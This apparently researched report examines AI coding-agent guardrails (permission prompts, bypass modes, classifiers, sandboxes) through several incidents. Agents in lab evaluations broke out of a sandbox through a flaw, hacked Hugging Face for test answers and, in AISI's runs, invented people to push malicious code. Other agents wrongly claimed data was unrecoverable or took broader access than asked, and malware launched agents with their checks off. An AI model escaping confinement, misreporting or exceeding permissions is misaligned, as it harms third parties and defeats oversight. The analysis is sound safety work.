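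Tassos accepted part of the blame, arguing that responsibility is shared between the user who trusts such a tool and the company that lets it issue an obviously catastrophic command. The Register doesn't report whether he chose Turbo mode himself or why, so speed is a plausible but undocumented motive. Google said it was investigating.

A permission prompt might not have prevented the deletion. Tassos knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript, and the prompt would have shown him a terse system command that differed from a harmless one mainly in its target folder. Anthropic's paid testers approved most commands that were clearly dangerous. A sandbox that confined the agent to the project folder would have blocked the deletion without needing his approval. *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D: Drive*, in the AI Incident Database, reports that attempts to recover the files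 largely failed, but The Register says he had backed up most of them elsewhere.

Three months earlier, malware had turned off coding agents' permission prompts on victims' computers. Attackers stole the credentials for publishing Nx, a software build tool downloaded 4.6 million times a week, and released infected versions on 26 August 2025. Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025), in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*, call it one of the first documented attacks of its kind to use coding agents. According to CyberInsider, the malware looked for agents already installed on the machine, including those from Anthropic and Google, started them with their permission checks off, and had them search for valuable files. It then uploaded what it found to public pages in the victim's GitHub account. The infected versions were online for just over five hours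 according to Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, and for four according to Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's review.

A programmer who kept every permission prompt on could still have been a victim, because that setting doesn't stop another program from starting a new session with different settings. An administrator's block on bypass mode would probably have prevented the attack through Claude Code.

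It would not have prevented the theft, though. The malware also scanned the disk for keys, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets without an agent, as Upwind's *Nx Build System Supply-Chain Compromise* describes. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) likewise describes a script for collecting credentials in each infected package. It is unclear how much the agents added. The main failure was in how Nx protected its publishing credentials, and the coding agents were one more tool the malware could use once it was running.

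### Safeguards switched off for testing

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in laboratories that had deliberately turned safeguards off. Developers and government testers want to measure a model's full ability, and a model that refuses or gets blocked will score below it. This is a kind of performance motive, but it is unrelated to saving time.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI ran the evaluation in July 2026 "with certain safeguards disabled so that the results reflect a model's true capabilities". The agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model, had no cyber classifiers to block them, no Auto-review, and none of the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model.

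One guardrail was off, but the agents did have a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. They got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the internal service that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their test tasks. Monitoring had raised an alarm on 27 June about earlier activity in the same series of evaluations, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

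OpenAI then tested whether its usual safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. Giving the models the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its earlier level. These effects are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, after the event, and knew what to look for. Flagging most of the dangerous actions is also a weaker result than stopping the agents. They tried again when a route failed, so a reviewer would have had to catch them repeatedly.

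The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, for which the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access open. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

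Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents stayed inside AISI's sandboxes and misused internet access they had been given. AISI had allowed this access so they could download tools. It admits that it had judged this acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision soon enough.

It is hard to tell how much the missing classifiers contributed. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counts five possible factors in AISI's technical report, including the disabled safeguards, open internet access and the lack of an explicit list of prohibited actions. AISI did not run a matching set with the classifiers on. That comparison might not have been informative, because classifiers designed to block hacking could have blocked the exercise itself. AISI is now limiting which sites the agents can reach, which would have prevented most of the unsanctioned actions while still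 allowing the exercise.

In both laboratories, agents were more likely to abandon the intended approach when they couldn't complete the task with it. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents behaved similarly in runs without this fault.

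Ordinary users may face a milder version of this problem. If a sandbox blocks a download that a task requires, the agent can't complete the task as instructed. It may then try to get around the block, even if its instructions forbid that.

### The incidents compared

| Incident | State of the guardrail | Who switched it off | Was speed the reason? | Would it have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
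| Replit database, July 2025 | Never there; the freeze was only an instruction | Nobody | No | Yes, if test and live data had been separate |
| Nx malware, August 2025 | Prompts off | The malware | No | Only the part of the theft that used agents |
| Antigravity drive, November 2025 | Prompts off | Apparently the user | Possibly; no reason given | Uncertain for a prompt; yes for a sandbox limited to the project |
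| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Never there; "wait" was only an instruction | Nobody | No | Probably, if the software had enforced the wait |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Classifiers and reviewer off; sandbox on but breached; an early alarm overridden | OpenAI | No; to measure full capability | Probably much of it, by OpenAI's own early tests |
| AISI's runs, July 2026 | Classifiers off; internet open | AISI | No; to measure full capability | Unknown for the classifiers; probably for network limits |

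None of these accounts describes a user who switched off a guardrail to work faster and then suffered harm that the guardrail would clearly have stopped. The Antigravity incident may be such a case, but it is uncertain why the user chose the setting and whether an approval prompt would have prevented the harm. In the surveys, people readily gave interruptions and deadlines as reasons for approving without reading. The incident accounts don't contradict this, because journalists and victims mostly describe what the agent did and seldom ask why someone chose a setting months earlier.

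For the four incidents outside the laboratories, restricting what the agent could access looks more dependable than asking the user. A separate database, a sandboxed project folder or an email account without permission to delete would each have worked even if the user wasn't paying attention. Nx is a partial exception, because the malware didn't need the agents. The Hugging Face breach shows that such limits can fail too, though the models that found the flaw were highly capable and were working on a hacking task without their usual safeguards.

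Ordinary precautions also reduced the damage. Lemkin recovered his data through a rollback, even though the agent had told him this was impossible, and Tassos had copies of most of his files. In the earlier formula, a backup lowers L, the size of the loss, whether or not a guardrail is on. A backup does not help against a leak, because whoever copied the file still has it.

### Why incidents can't give a rate

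An incident report describes a session that went wrong. To find out how much risk a setting adds, one also needs to know how many sessions used that setting and went well. If *a* is the share of incidents that happened with the guardrail off, and *b* is the share of all sessions that ran with it off, the risk with the guardrail off, relative to the risk with it on, is

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

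Suppose a quarter of all sessions run without the guardrail. If half of the incidents come from those sessions, they are three times as risky as the others. They are no riskier if they account for only a quarter of the incidents, even though each incident would still make a convincing story about the dangers of switching guardrails off.

The published figures are not yet suitable for this formula. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 28% of the reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues studied. Combined with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, this would give a relative risk of only 1.1. But the reports covered several products and included security flaws that may have harmed nobody. Zhong and colleagues also counted only the cases in which automatic approval contributed to the problem, not every case in which it was on. Even good figures for *a*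 and *b* would not separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the kind of work people do with it.

Whether an incident becomes public depends on who it happens to. Lemkin had a large audience of software founders, and Yue's job was to make AI systems follow instructions, but a student who loses a week's work may tell nobody.

A collection of public incidents will also tend to make bypass mode look worse, compared with prompts, than it is, because people assign blame unevenly. When Tassos posted about his drive, other Reddit users quickly pointed to Turbo mode. Someone who approves a bad command at a prompt has less reason to publicise the mistake because it is embarrassing. If the story does come out, people will probably blame the agent or the user's carelessness, and few will blame the permission prompts. Yet the 6.3% in Anthropic's flagged sessions suggests that serious harm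 with prompts on is not unusual.

Harm that a guardrail prevents usually leaves no public record, but Anthropic has described three cases in which auto mode blocked an agent that its own staff were using. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public site. In another, it was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed other people's training jobs. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. With the classifier off, any of these could have become an incident as well known as Replit's. But Anthropic picked these examples to support its product and did not say how many harmful actions got through in the same period.

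The explanations agents give in incident reports also need care, because a model writes them when someone asks what happened, and they may not reflect what caused the action. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the Replit agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part", and Antigravity's agent produced a similar apology. The Replit agent was wrong even about whether the data could be restored, which was easy to check.

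Incident databases can add errors. OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an incident monitor entry with a summary labeled as AI-generated, describes the tool as "bypassing safeguards". The Register reported that the agent was in a mode that let it run commands without asking. A researcher who relied on the summary would count this as a guardrail failure, even though the confirmation prompts had been off from the start.

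## What followed when companies changed the default

Changing a default affects everyone who leaves the setting alone, so a company can learn how people respond by comparing their settings before and after the change. Anthropic changed a default in Claude Code in 2026. Meta and Google have also changed defaults, sometimes by removing a guardrail themselves.

### From manual approval to a classifier

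Anthropic replaced Claude Code's default in stages. The September dates in the table come from *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a guide by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. The other dates come from Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Auto mode became available as an option, first on the Team plan |
| June | Customers using Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft could opt in |
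| 7 August | Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team users for the classifier's tokens |
| 14 August | Auto mode became the default for new sessions on those plans |
| 19 September | The separate charge ended for Enterprise and API customers |
| 28 September | Auto mode became the default for interactive sessions on every plan |
| Late October | Planned start of auto mode as the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

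The new default mostly changed the mode for people who had never chosen one. When a terminal session starts, Claude Code uses the mode set in the launch command, then the one in the user's saved settings, and the built-in default only if neither is set. Someone who types the bypass flag therefore still gets bypass mode. Users who had saved another mode as their default kept it, but according to Anthropic's documentation, they saw a one-time prompt offering to switch to auto mode.

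Before the change, a quarter of sessions started in bypass mode, and that share may therefore not have fallen much at first. The effect could be larger later, as new users join who never see the constant prompts that drive people to bypass mode. If annoyance caused much of the rise in automatic approval that Anthropic measured in February, people who started after August should be less likely than earlier users to switch to bypass mode as they gain experience.

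Anthropic has not published figures on bypass mode use since the change, on how many people switch the classifier off, or on how many users accepted the one-time offer. The last figure would be especially useful because it would show how many people in bypass mode accept a replacement when switching takes one click.

The staggered dates would allow a better comparison than a simple before and after. For about six weeks, individual and Team users had the new default while Enterprise and API users still had Manual mode. Let b₀ and b₁ be the share of bypass sessions in the first group before and after 14 August, and c₀ and c₁ the same shares in the second group. The estimated effect of the change is

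(b₁ − b₀) − (c₁ − c₀)

If bypass sessions fell from 25% to 18% in the first group and from 25% to 22% in the second, the estimated effect would be a fall of four percentage points. The other three points would reflect something that affected both groups, such as a new model. The estimate would combine the effects of the default and the price, because a week earlier Anthropic had dropped the classifier charge for the first group. Some Enterprise administrators may also have turned auto mode on early.

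Companies can now collect part of this evidence themselves. Anthropic (2026) says that since 15 October, the monitoring data Claude Code can send to a customer's systems has included the permission mode and the classifier's verdict for each decision.

So far, the only evidence on what users did comes from customers Anthropic chose to interview. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he had wanted the pace of bypass mode without the risk of prompt injection, and that auto mode was the better choice. He still switches out of auto mode to work on production infrastructure, where he checks each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Both men switch to closer review when a mistake would affect other people. That is encouraging, but two interviews in a promotional article aren't enough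 to show how common the habit is.

On 16 October, Anthropic also reversed part of the change by returning some non-interactive runs to Manual mode, including those on third-party cloud services. It gave no reason in the release notes.

The October extension has less evidence behind it than the August change. Anthropic acknowledges that the safety data in its August post are specific to Claude Code. Its testers read shell commands, but many people use the other Claude apps for things like documents and email. Yan's participants stopped more than half of the overreach when they judged every action from plain-language prompts, so replacing readable prompts with a classifier could remove more protection than it did in Claude Code. One customer, Garner Health manager Evan Magnussen, has already set the classifier not to approve messages to other people.

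### Turning off the last deletion check

Until the autumn of 2026, Claude Code's bypass mode always asked for approval before running a command it recognised as deleting a critical location, such as the user's home folder. Anthropic's documentation of 23 September listed these deletions among the actions that no mode approves automatically. By 2 December, the documentation included an exception that lets users in bypass mode turn off the prompt for dangerous `rm` commands, which delete files.

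The check stops some harmless commands because Claude Code can't always tell from a command's text what it will delete. For example, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named by the variable `DIR`, but if `DIR` is empty, it tries to delete the whole disk.

An off switch is easiest to justify in a disposable container. The files there are copies, the agent may need to clear them as part of the job, and a false alarm interrupts work without protecting anything valuable. The user has also accepted the risks of bypass mode.

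However, Anthropic had already made these interruptions less disruptive. From 23 September, according to Morph, a deletion prompt left unanswered for two minutes counted as a refusal, and the agent received advice on rewriting the command safely. Since 22 October, the desktop app and the VS Code extension have refused such commands immediately so that unattended sessions can continue. The check should therefore rarely stall an agent working overnight, so users have less reason to remove it.

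Approval fatigue isn't a good reason to remove the deletion prompt in bypass mode either. Granola's *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode* argues that a programmer who has tired of prompts is effectively in bypass mode but still has to sit at the keyboard. That argument applies to prompts that appear every few minutes. Deletion prompts in bypass mode are rare and concern something plainly dangerous, so people are more likely to read them.

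The earlier formula also supports keeping the check on an ordinary computer. Suppose the prompt appears once a week and takes a minute to answer, which adds up to 52 minutes a year. If the user would bear all of a 1,000-hour loss, the prompt is worth keeping if it has at least about a one in 1,150 chance of preventing that loss each year. In a disposable container, the loss is close to zero, so the prompt isn't worth 52 minutes a year. A reasonable compromise would be to offer the off switch only inside a container or virtual machine.

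One incident illustrates both the danger and the limits of the check. Lautier's *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve* describes how Zac, an American mortgage seller, let Claude Code work in bypass mode on the night of 6 October. The agent assembled a command incorrectly in PowerShell, a Windows command language, and emptied his C drive. Zac recovered 98% of his files from a nightly backup, then wrote his own rules against deleting important folders. He argued that such protection should be built in from the start.

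Of the incidents in this report, this one comes closest to a user giving up a guardrail to work uninterrupted and losing something it would have saved. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. He has an interest in defending the product, and nobody has published a test of his claim. But an ordinary permission prompt would probably have prevented the loss, because the command could not have run without Zac's approval and he was not there to give it.

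The built-in deletion check evidently did not stop this command. On 16 November, Anthropic made Claude Code ask about more PowerShell commands, even in bypass mode, although Morph's list doesn't connect this change with Zac's case. Anthropic made bypass mode stricter by default in the same months that it let users remove one of the mode's remaining checks.

Even a well-maintained check on commands can miss a deletion hidden in a script. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clean up temporary files. A test correctly identified his home folder as too dangerous to delete, but the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable and deleted the folder. The article doesn't give his permission mode, but it reports that Claude's safeguards had moved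 the task to an older model, which may have contributed to the mistake. A fallback that keeps work going after a block can therefore introduce its own risk.

### Developers who remove guardrails themselves

Meta removed a default guardrail from Llama 2, its open-weight model, in August 2023, about three weeks after the model's release. The guardrail was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation, telling the model to be helpful but safe and to avoid harmful or unethical content. Users complained that the model refused harmless questions, and Meta accepted that overly broad instructions to be cautious could cause this. Meta recommended removing the prompt as the default but kept it as an example for anyone who wanted it.

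Meta's change removed only the prompt. The model still had the refusals it had learned in training, so a developer who followed the new default had less protection but still had some. Meta couldn't count how many people kept the old prompt, because users ran the model on their own computers.

Google made a similar choice when it released new versions of Gemini 1.5 in September 2024. It stopped applying its adjustable content filters by default and let developers choose their own settings. Developers still could not change other protections, such as those concerning child safety. As with Customer.io's filters, the adjustable filters were off even for developers who never opened the settings.

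In both cases, the company decided that false positives or a lack of choice justified a weaker default. Neither change shows how many users wanted less protection, because a default also applies to people who have no opinion about it.

In the spring of 2026, users protested on Google's developer forum that filtering in AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, seemed to have become stricter. They wrote that the system used to stop an answer where it triggered a safety check, but now deleted the whole answer. Blocked requests still used up quota or money, they said, and they often couldn't tell what had caused the block. Several complained that answers were blocked even when they had set the adjustable filters to "off" or "block none".

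By mid-June, the busiest thread had 251 replies and 7,290 views, up from 157 replies and 3,128 views in mid-April. The anger persisted, but these counts don't measure how many people shared it, since one person can post many replies and satisfied users have little reason to post. Some complaints were about fiction and role-play, where a filter may be more likely to flag a harmless scene as a real danger.

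Users objected to how the filtering worked as well as how strict it was. Deleting a finished answer wastes the time users spent waiting for it, and a control labelled "off" misleads them about what they have chosen if another check keeps running. Google could have reduced both problems without filtering less, for instance by keeping the acceptable part of an answer and explaining which protections the controls did not cover.

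Some users threatened to move to another service. When a guardrail can't be switched off, leaving is the main alternative for someone who finds that it hurts performance too much, and the developer's usage records would show a lost customer rather than a disabled guardrail. The forum posts don't show how many users left.

### What keeps a guardrail on

The best evidence is for making guardrails less annoying, though most of it comes from outside AI. Lane systems in American cars, for example, were on far more often after manufacturers improved them. For coding agents, the only evidence is accounts such as Kunsman's and OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review, where some staff may not have been allowed to remove the sandbox. Anthropic had described the classifier charge as small from the start, so dropping it probably helped less than reducing interruptions did.

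On 6 November, Anthropic added another way to cut interruptions, a setting that denies any action that would otherwise wait for approval and lets the agent continue. Users keep the protection without having to wait, but a task may fail if it needs a denied action. Anthropic hasn't published data on how often that happens or how many people use the setting.

An administrator's lock stops employees from selecting a forbidden mode. Anthropic's settings documentation has included a lock on bypass mode since at least October 2025. A lock is stricter than a company-wide default, such as the one Garner Health set for its 550 employees, because people can switch away from a default. But someone locked out of bypass mode can still approve every prompt without reading it, create a broad allow-rule or use a different agent. Administrators can prevent employees from adding their own allow-rules by setting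 Claude Code to accept only the organisation's permission rules. No published study has measured what employees do after a lock, but the German factory research suggests that they will look for a way around it if the guardrail makes their work impossible.

Requiring an application, as Stability AI does, slows applicants down and lets the developer check their reasons. It also identifies who is responsible if something goes wrong. Stability AI hasn't published how many customers apply, how many it rejects or what rejected applicants do next. The method can work only while the developer runs the model or controls access to it.

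A frightening name seems to be a weak deterrent. Claude Code users had to opt in to a mode whose launch flag begins with "dangerously", yet a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. Some programmers save the flag under a short alias such as `yolo`, so they no longer see the warning each time. Granola's article reverses the warning, expressing more worry about engineers who don't use the flag than about those who do. But the share might have been higher with a milder name, and nobody has published a comparison. Willison thinks the danger justifies the name. The name does at least warn people of the risk, whereas Google's "Turbo mode" advertises only speed.

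A sandbox limits what an agent can damage when users turn off permission prompts, though it doesn't discourage them from doing so. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only inside an isolated container or virtual machine, but it hasn't said how many users follow this advice. Past incidents give fairly good evidence that sandboxes would help, since one limited to the project folder would have protected the drives that Antigravity and Claude Code emptied. The evidence that people keep the sandbox on is weaker, because it can also block useful work.

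Anthropic has had to make such trade-offs in its own sandbox. On 20 October, it added a setting that lets sandboxed commands on Linux run programs such as the Chromium browser, but also lets those commands get around the sandbox's file protections. Ten days later, it added another that, in every mode including bypass, stops Claude's file-editing tools from writing outside the project. That setting doesn't cover shell commands, which can also write files. A user who wants reliable protection therefore has to understand several overlapping settings, and the number of sandboxes in use would be a poor measure of how many people are well protected.

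### Legal duties on deployers

The law can also discourage a deployer from removing a guardrail. The European Union's AI Act requires deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to follow the provider's instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, so a reviewer who approves everything unread may not satisfy the Act.

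If a recruitment system includes a human review of each rejection and its instructions require that review, an employer who switched it off to save time would probably breach these duties. Replacing the person with an approval classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act requires human oversight. A deployer who substantially changes a high-risk system can also take on the provider's much longer list of duties.

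The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, they won't apply to most of the people described in this report, because an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system and the Act's duties on deployers exclude personal, non-professional use.

Where the duties apply, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). An employer would then bear some of the consequences that previously fell on rejected applicants, and would have more reason to keep the review step even if it slowed recruitment.
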